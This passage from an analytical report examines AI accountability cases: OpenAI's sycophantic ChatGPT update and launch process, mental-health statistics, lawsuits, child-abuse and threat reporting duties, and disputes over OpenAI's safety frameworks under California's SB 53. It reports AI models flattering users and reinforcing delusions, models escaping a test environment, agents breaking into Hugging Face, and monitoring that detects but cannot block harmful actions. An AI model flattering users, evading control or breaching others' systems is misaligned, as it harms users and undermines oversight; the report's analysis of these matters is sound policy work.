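|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Scores | Generally good | Supported launch |
| Safety tests | Scores | No reported obstacle | Could block launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Favourable | Main reason for launch |
| Expert testers | Opinions | "Slightly off" | Considered and overruled |
| Flattery | No test | None | None |

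OpenAI decided to launch the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Ocasio's theory of attention explains only part of the failure, because the decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but had no rule for weighing an opinion against a favourable number.

OpenAI had some reason to overrule the testers, since it would release very little if it stopped every time an expert disliked a model's tone. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, and a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law. OpenAI had trained the model to win approval and then checked whether users approved of it, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers were honest.

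### The weight of usage figures

By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that some colleagues had objected when the company began tracking usage closely in early 2023. Researchers had previously cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

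A product's return rate can rise because people find it useful or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but it makes a rising return rate poor evidence that users are well.

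Like usage, capability was a competing goal. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, partly to keep recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The testers' misgivings about HH never had a numerical target or a deadline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone weakened a safety test to reach the usage goal.

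### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers before launch and publish fuller notes on small updates.

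ChatGPT seems to flatter people less than it did. OpenAI says GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. The same report cites two outside studies that found later models safer. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 improved substantially on GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

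It is harder to tell whether launch decisions changed. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance as dangers of sycophancy, but it launched a version of GPT-5 on 15 August without specific tests for emotional reliance, delusions, psychosis or mania. It ran such tests on that version only later, so the scores could not have affected the decision to launch. The model gave acceptable answers in 27 percent of the mental-health cases and 51 percent of those on emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so the model would have done much better in ordinary conversations.

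OpenAI released an improved version on 3 October and made both subjects part of its standard tests for future models. The update also raised the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions from 49 to 52 percent. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for better answers to people in distress. But OpenAI didn't specify in its May promise or its October addendum how bad a result must be to stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied its new rule. The most convincing evidence that it did would be a launch it stopped because testers disliked a model with good scores, but its October 2025 publications describe no such case.

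### The mental-health figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week and how much better the company's October model responds to them.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
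| Fall in poor responses in real conversations, compared with the August model | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Poor responses in hard test cases, August and October models | 73%, then 8% | 23%, then 9% | 50%, then 3% |
| Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The suicide figure in the first row counts users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

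These percentages measure what OpenAI's detection system flags, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80 percent of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, that adds about 300 people, for a total of 700, or 0.07 percent. The published figure would then be 40 percent too high, and 43 percent of the people it counted would have been flagged wrongly. A system that missed more cases could instead make the figure too low.

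The improvement figures depend on who did the grading. AI models graded the hard test cases. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses for the comparison with GPT-4o, and they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say who or what graded the real conversations. With advice from clinicians, the company also wrote the guides that define a good response, and it used them to train the model and track its progress. That probably makes the automated scores higher than an outsider's would be.

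The AI graders found that poor responses to the mental-health cases fell by 89 percent, from 73 to 8 percent. The clinicians found a fall of only 39 percent, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the test cases may have differed, but the clinicians' figure is more trustworthy.

The claim of a 65 percent improvement in real conversations also lacks a starting rate. If ChatGPT had responded badly to 10 percent of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, a 65 percent fall would still leave 42,000 people a week with a poor response. A starting rate of 1 percent would leave 4,200.

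These figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse, since a user who shows signs of mania may have been ill for years. They also don't cover the April update, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress at that time, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Reporters can't calculate a rate from such cases. Some mental-health professionals told them that OpenAI may be understating the risk, citing studies suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking, a much larger group than those who show signs of psychosis in any one week.

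### The lawsuits

At least 13 lawsuits allege that GPT-4o harmed users or their families, according to Digital Trends. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), in National Law Review, reported that a California court order consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2026. Five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four more private suits followed in October. In a separate federal case, a judge allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue its suit alongside the state proceedings, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

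Ten states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. Oregon made a similar accusation on 17 November in a suit for at least $2 billion, according to *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

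OpenAI denied responsibility in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, and attributed any harm to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a service. If a court accepts that description, the product-liability claims could fail, because product-liability law covers products. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

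Most of these cases can't depend on HH, which the public used for only a few days. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). The cases could still reveal more about the launch, since a court may order OpenAI to hand over what its testers wrote.

### Whether a reporting duty would have helped

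No reporting duty covered the April update. The European duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August, and California's SB 53 took effect eight months after the update. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a similar episode today, because the reports it requires at release concern catastrophic risk and its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't include a chatbot that flatters people.

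Requiring OpenAI to report the episode afterwards would have changed little. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the full release and published its detailed account within a week, well inside California's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents. Requiring it to publish test results before launch might not have helped either, because the scores were good and OpenAI could have left the testers' doubts out of the report. OpenAI also considered the update fairly subtle and said little about it in the release notes, so a rule that applied only to major releases would not have covered it.

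OpenAI might have decided differently if developers had been required to list every behaviour that their own rules discourage, with a test result for each. It would have had to give a score for sycophancy or admit that it had none, and anyone who wanted to delay the launch could have cited more than a feeling. The company could still have chosen an easy test or launched despite a bad score.

OpenAI's searches of users' conversations offer some support for this view. In early 2025 its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child-abuse material, which US law requires companies to report when they find it. They did not look for signs that a user was suicidal or losing touch with reality, which no law required OpenAI to report.

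## Child-abuse material and threats of violence: one reporting duty and one judgement call

AI developers look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and threats of violence in much the same way. Software flags an upload or a conversation, and an employee may then review it. US law requires a company that finds apparent CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes such reports to the police. No equivalent law applied in June 2025, when OpenAI's staff reviewed the account of a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

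### The duty to report

The duty comes from section 2258A of the U.S. federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. An online provider must send a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence. The section doesn't require providers to monitor their users or search for such material, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes scanning against its list of known images as voluntary. The list consists of hashes, short codes that identify files. At the end of 2025, 78 companies used it, although more than 2,000 had registered to make reports.

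A company that doesn't scan for child-abuse material will rarely gain actual knowledge of it, so it can obey the law and file almost nothing. The state AI laws have a similar weakness, because their deadlines also start only when a developer knows of an incident.

Congress widened the duty in 2024 with the REPORT Act. Providers must now also report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and they face higher fines if they knowingly and wilfully fail to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. The maximum fine for a first failure rose from $150,000 to $600,000 for small organisations and $850,000 for large ones, with up to $1 million for later failures, according to *REPORT Act*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group. Providers must also keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days.

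Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking itself surely did not grow twelvefold in two years, so companies had probably been seeing many such cases without reporting them, or not looking closely enough to recognise them.

The law is more lenient with providers when a child sex offence is only planned. They may report signs of one but don't have to, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*.

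### What OpenAI's report counts measure

OpenAI publishes its totals every six months. The 2024 figures below come from the December 2025 WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and its earlier half-yearly report.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
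| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose 79-fold in the first year, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. An average report covered 3.4 pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed how it divides material among reports, which makes the rise look more than three times as large. OpenAI also says that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports in the worst cases, so the total is not a count of offenders or victims.

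ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, according to WIRED, so the 23-fold rise in reported content was still a nearly sixfold rise per user. OpenAI attributed the rise to having more users, more capacity to review material, and more features that accept images. These explanations are plausible but don't rule out a rise in abuse as well. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was only 69 percent. Weekly users grew by about 60 percent between April and October 2025 alone, so user growth might explain most of that increase.

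The public totals are not enough to separate these explanations. OpenAI would also have to publish how many uploads and conversations it handled, what share it scanned and how many accounts were behind the reports. It would also need to keep one detector unchanged for comparison, for example by running its 2024 detector on a random sample of uploads every six months. If that detector flagged a constant share while total reports per user rose, the likely causes would be wider scanning or better detection. A rising share would suggest more abuse, unless the mix of uploads had changed, for example because more people were sending photographs.

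### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received about 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, and Amazon filed 1.1 million of them. Amazon had scanned images and videos from the public web before training AI models on them, and it removed and reported anything that seemed to match known abuse material. Its reports contained almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. The law did not require Amazon to include these details, but Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

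Nearly all of the reports were also wrong. Amazon puts the number from training data at 1,098,047 in its transparency report for 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 percent. Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything. Its detector was not bad by the usual standard, since it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the billions of items scanned, but genuine abuse material was so rare that false matches far outnumbered real ones.

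Amazon told Bloomberg that it lacked the details that would make a report useful because of how it had obtained the data. But it later gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed material, so it could evidently recover some of what investigators needed, at least for a few thousand items.

The public misread the count too. The CyberTipline form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", which a company might tick for an image that AI created or for a real photograph in its training data. In July 2025 the New York Times described 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year as a flood of AI-generated material. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and says none involved AI-generated images. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the misunderstanding lasted six months and reached the press release for a Senate bill. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it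 was planning a more detailed reporting system, but that companies would still choose how much to disclose.

The duty encourages this kind of reporting because a company risks a fine if it knowingly fails to report, but not if it sends a report that nobody can use. Still, other AI companies worked under the same law, and McNulty said they filed far fewer reports and included the key details. Amazon could have done the same. In early 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvement in reports from Amazon and from xAI, whose reports had also often failed to show where an offence took place.

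### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays an investigation by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw the messages as a sign of real danger and wanted to call. OpenAI's rule for contacting the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its leaders decided that the account did not meet that standard and banned it instead.

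On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, and the Wall Street Journal made the earlier ban public about ten days later.

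Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. He would not say whether the government would regulate chatbots but said all options were open, according to Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says*. Two days after the meeting, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to him that the company had loosened its referral rule some months earlier, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts also helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rule. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's detection software and a better system for catching banned users who came back.

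Van Rootselaar was one of those users. She began using a second account soon after the ban and continued until the shooting, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). OpenAI found the account only after the authorities released her name. The ban therefore did little to keep her off ChatGPT, and OpenAI lost track of someone its staff feared.

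Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental-health concerns, so a warning from OpenAI could have added to what they knew. But US prosecutors allege that another person gave Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the shooting, after the June 2025 ban. That person has pleaded not guilty. There may have been no definite plan for OpenAI or the police to find in June.

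As with the testers' doubts about ChatGPT's April 2025 update, the warning reached people with authority, and the result depended on how seriously they took it.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

OpenAI used to refer roughly 15 to 30 cases to the police each year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another account of the Journal's reporting. In the summer of 2025, employees met to discuss roughly ten cases and decide on criteria for referral. The investigators wanted far more referrals. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company worried that unannounced police visits would distress young people and their families.

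In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals, a yearly rate of over 800 and at least 27 times the old rate. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline, and *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no breakdown. The looser rule probably explains much of the increase. But the total doesn't show how many of these users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It could include the outcomes of its referrals in that report.

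Victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI, which has asked the court to dismiss the shooting lawsuits. The company argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also wanted to keep the chat logs secret, but on 3 December 2026 a federal judge ordered their release with narrow redactions (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The logs may allow outsiders to judge whether the messages of June 2025 fell below OpenAI's threshold.

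### Why an accurate detector makes so many false referrals

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. If the company refers every flagged user to the police, only about one referral in 1,000 concerns someone planning an attack. At 20 hours of police work each, the referrals would take about 2 million hours to check, or a year's work for more than 1,000 officers.

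Human review can improve this a great deal. Suppose reviewers look for credible threats and refer 90 percent of the real attackers but only 1 percent of the harmless users. If the company also requires signs that an attack is imminent, they refer about 40 percent of the attackers and 0.05 percent of the harmless users.

| Referral rule | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are correct | Attackers missed |
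|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Credible threat | 89 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| Credible and imminent threat | 40 | 50 | 44% | 60 |

The strictest rule produces the most reliable referrals, but it misses 49 more attackers than the middle one. Most people would probably accept 950 extra mistaken police visits for a chance to stop 49 attacks. They might feel differently if only one of the 100 million users were planning an attack, because the middle rule would still send police to about 1,000 harmless people. Nobody knows how many ChatGPT users are planning attacks, so OpenAI can't calculate the best threshold, though it could learn something from the outcomes of past referrals.

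### Arguments over a duty to report threats

Opponents of a broad duty worry first about privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Some of them might stop asking for help if they thought a conversation could lead to a police visit.

Violent writing is also a poor guide to violent acts. OpenAI's staff debated the case of a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the school. The company did not refer him, and employees know of no violence by him since. Software sometimes misclassifies an image, but the image either shows child abuse or doesn't, whereas judging whether someone will carry out an attack requires a prediction. That may be why federal law lets providers decide whether to report planned child sex offences.

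Reports of threats could easily overwhelm police. NCMEC flagged about 53,000 of its 21.3 million reports in 2025, or roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and it has specialist staff and software to sort them. A law on threats would need a similar body. Heavy fines for failing to report would make the problem worse if companies protected themselves by referring everything, as Amazon nearly did with its training data.

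Supporters can answer that the present arrangement lets a company decide how much risk strangers should bear. OpenAI has to weigh their safety against its users' trust and its own legal costs, and it can change its threshold without asking anyone. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, an OpenAI executive told a British public inquiry in November 2026 that experts on the company's legal team still made the judgement calls after the shooting. A legal duty would strengthen the position of employees who want to call the police. It would also get warnings to people who can combine them with other evidence, such as earlier visits to the same house. The rise in trafficking reports after 2024 suggests that companies report much more when the law requires it.

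A narrow duty to report threats looks better than a broad one or none. It could apply once a human reviewer finds a threat credible, even without proof that an attack is imminent, and specify what the report must contain. That would avoid most of Amazon's errors. But a company could still escape the duty by reviewing fewer flags or discouraging staff from recording their conclusions. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require some searching, which they deliberately left out of the child-abuse law. If the government compelled searches, American courts might treat the companies as agents of the state and throw out evidence they had gathered without a warrant.

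## OpenAI's published safety framework and the complaints under California law

OpenAI can change its rule for calling the police whenever it likes. It has less freedom with its rules on catastrophic risk, because California has required large AI developers to publish and follow such rules since January 2026. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, in February 2026 over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and in September over GPT-6 Astra and the two releases before it. OpenAI says it has complied with the law.

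### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides the full wording in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

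California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. The legislature set no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards, so a company can make modest promises and still have a valid framework.

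The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

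The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, and nothing in the section excuses a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it, although the attorney general might be less inclined to sue in that case.

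According to the law firm Goodwin, the attorney general can sue over a breach of any of these rules, and the fine depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its promises, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. A model with High capability could, for example, carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target without help. OpenAI wasn't certain that this model could, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

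Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The dispute is about which safeguards this requires. Some protect against misuse by customers, and others against misalignment, where the model itself works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project said that the High rating required both kinds and that OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

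OpenAI replied that the complaint misread the framework. In the system card, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

| Reading | What triggers misalignment safeguards | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
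|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cybersecurity capability | Required |
| OpenAI | High cybersecurity capability together with long-range autonomy | Not required, because OpenAI judged that the model lacked the autonomy |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long would struggle to copy itself out of the company or sabotage a research project. There is also a little evidence that the text was unclear before anyone had a reason to argue about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale, but qualifies this with "probably".

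Still, the analyst's best guess was the reading the Midas Project later adopted. OpenAI conceded that its wording could give that impression, and published its own interpretation only on the day it released the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. If OpenAI had noticed the problem a week earlier, it could have amended the framework and justified the change afterwards, which would have removed most of the complaint.

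The two sides disagree less about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for about five months, and by February the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard software. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could detect a harmful action but not block it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks, which describes its protections and verifies that they work. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI had more or less admitted that its safeguards fell short.

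The model's autonomy therefore matters, and the evidence about it is mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

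Other results in the same system card suggest the opposite. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. The evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception but a greater ability to sabotage AI research. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do, as OpenAI's partly was.

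OpenAI also handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out. It could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, since it lacked a good test, but it assumed that the model fell short. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

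### The missing assessments for Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with up to three tiers of increasing danger for each. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. In the highest, monitors can't reliably detect whether the model is evading human control.

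OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. It objected especially to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

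OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It told Forlini that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity.

This reply is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. The new framework's description of its second tier closely follows the definition of High in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, so a reader can convert one rating into the other. OpenAI also never explicitly promised to publish a tier number for every model. It wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

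The reply is less convincing on loss of control, a risk that the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary when it released the model; if it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework. The category was also mandatory, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

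In its defence, OpenAI could argue that a formal rating was not yet practicable, since it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It could also argue that tests published under other headings, such as deception or AI self-improvement, amount to the required summary. Forlini found no section in the system cards that corresponded to the category, but the statute doesn't prescribe headings. A court would have to decide whether the scattered results were enough.

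No public enforcement action appears to have followed either complaint as of early December 2026. The attorney general has opened an inquiry into a separate matter, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### Whether companies now promise less

A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. If a company promised to block every suspicious action by its agents within one second, the attorney general could check that promise against the company's logs. A promise of "appropriate monitoring" would be much harder to test. A law that punishes broken promises without requiring ambitious ones therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. It also gives managers a reason to spend time with lawyers on what their promises require, when that time might be better spent on dangers the promises don't mention.

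Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project argues that companies have responded to pressures of this sort. The project is the complainant in both OpenAI disputes, so it is hardly neutral, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives enough detail to distinguish what companies did from why they may have done it.

| Company and date | Documented change | Company's explanation | Did SB 53 cause it? |
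|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, shortly before January 2026 | Published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 | To comply with the law | Yes, but a wish to limit liability is an inference |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Said misalignment safeguards also depend on long-range autonomy | The old wording was ambiguous | Possibly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | Competitors would keep going | Probably not |
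| OpenAI, May 2026 | Published a separate Frontier Governance Framework | To explain how it meets its legal duties | Yes, but a wish to limit liability is an inference |

Anthropic's older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained detailed commitments. According to Gallagher, the company's legal framework is much less detailed and defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. OpenAI likewise has one document for its legal duties and another for practices that may go beyond them. This separation is consistent with wanting to limit what the state can enforce, but companies might also separate the documents because regulators and engineers need different things from them.

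Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic had already kept separate from its legal framework, so SB 53 had never made it enforceable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, blamed competition for the decision. The revision that removed the pause also introduced regular Risk Reports.

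The dispute over Google is about how the company applied its framework, and Gallagher reports no change to the text. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". It first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean users had the model for a week before Google published its safety information.

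xAI's troubles began before the law took effect. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That could be real progress or an example of Goodhart's law, and the score alone doesn't show which. In any case, companies were evidently willing to bend their rules when nobody could fine them.

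OpenAI's conduct since May also doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. Its legal framework includes harmful manipulation and most kinds of loss of control, probably because it also has to satisfy the European code. OpenAI's voluntary framework does not rate these risks. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI may have learned from the Hugging Face break-in. It may also prefer a rule to a voluntary promise because a rule would also bind its competitors.

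The fines are probably too small to explain much of this behaviour. Bad publicity, or a finding that plaintiffs could use in other lawsuits, would worry a general counsel more.

### The case for enforceable frameworks

Supporters of the law can reply that outsiders found these discrepancies because the companies had written their rules down. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a small non-profit could compare OpenAI's published rule with its published system card, and it got an answer from the company within days. No such document existed for flattery tests in April 2025, when OpenAI's testers had doubts about a model despite its good scores but no written rule to cite.

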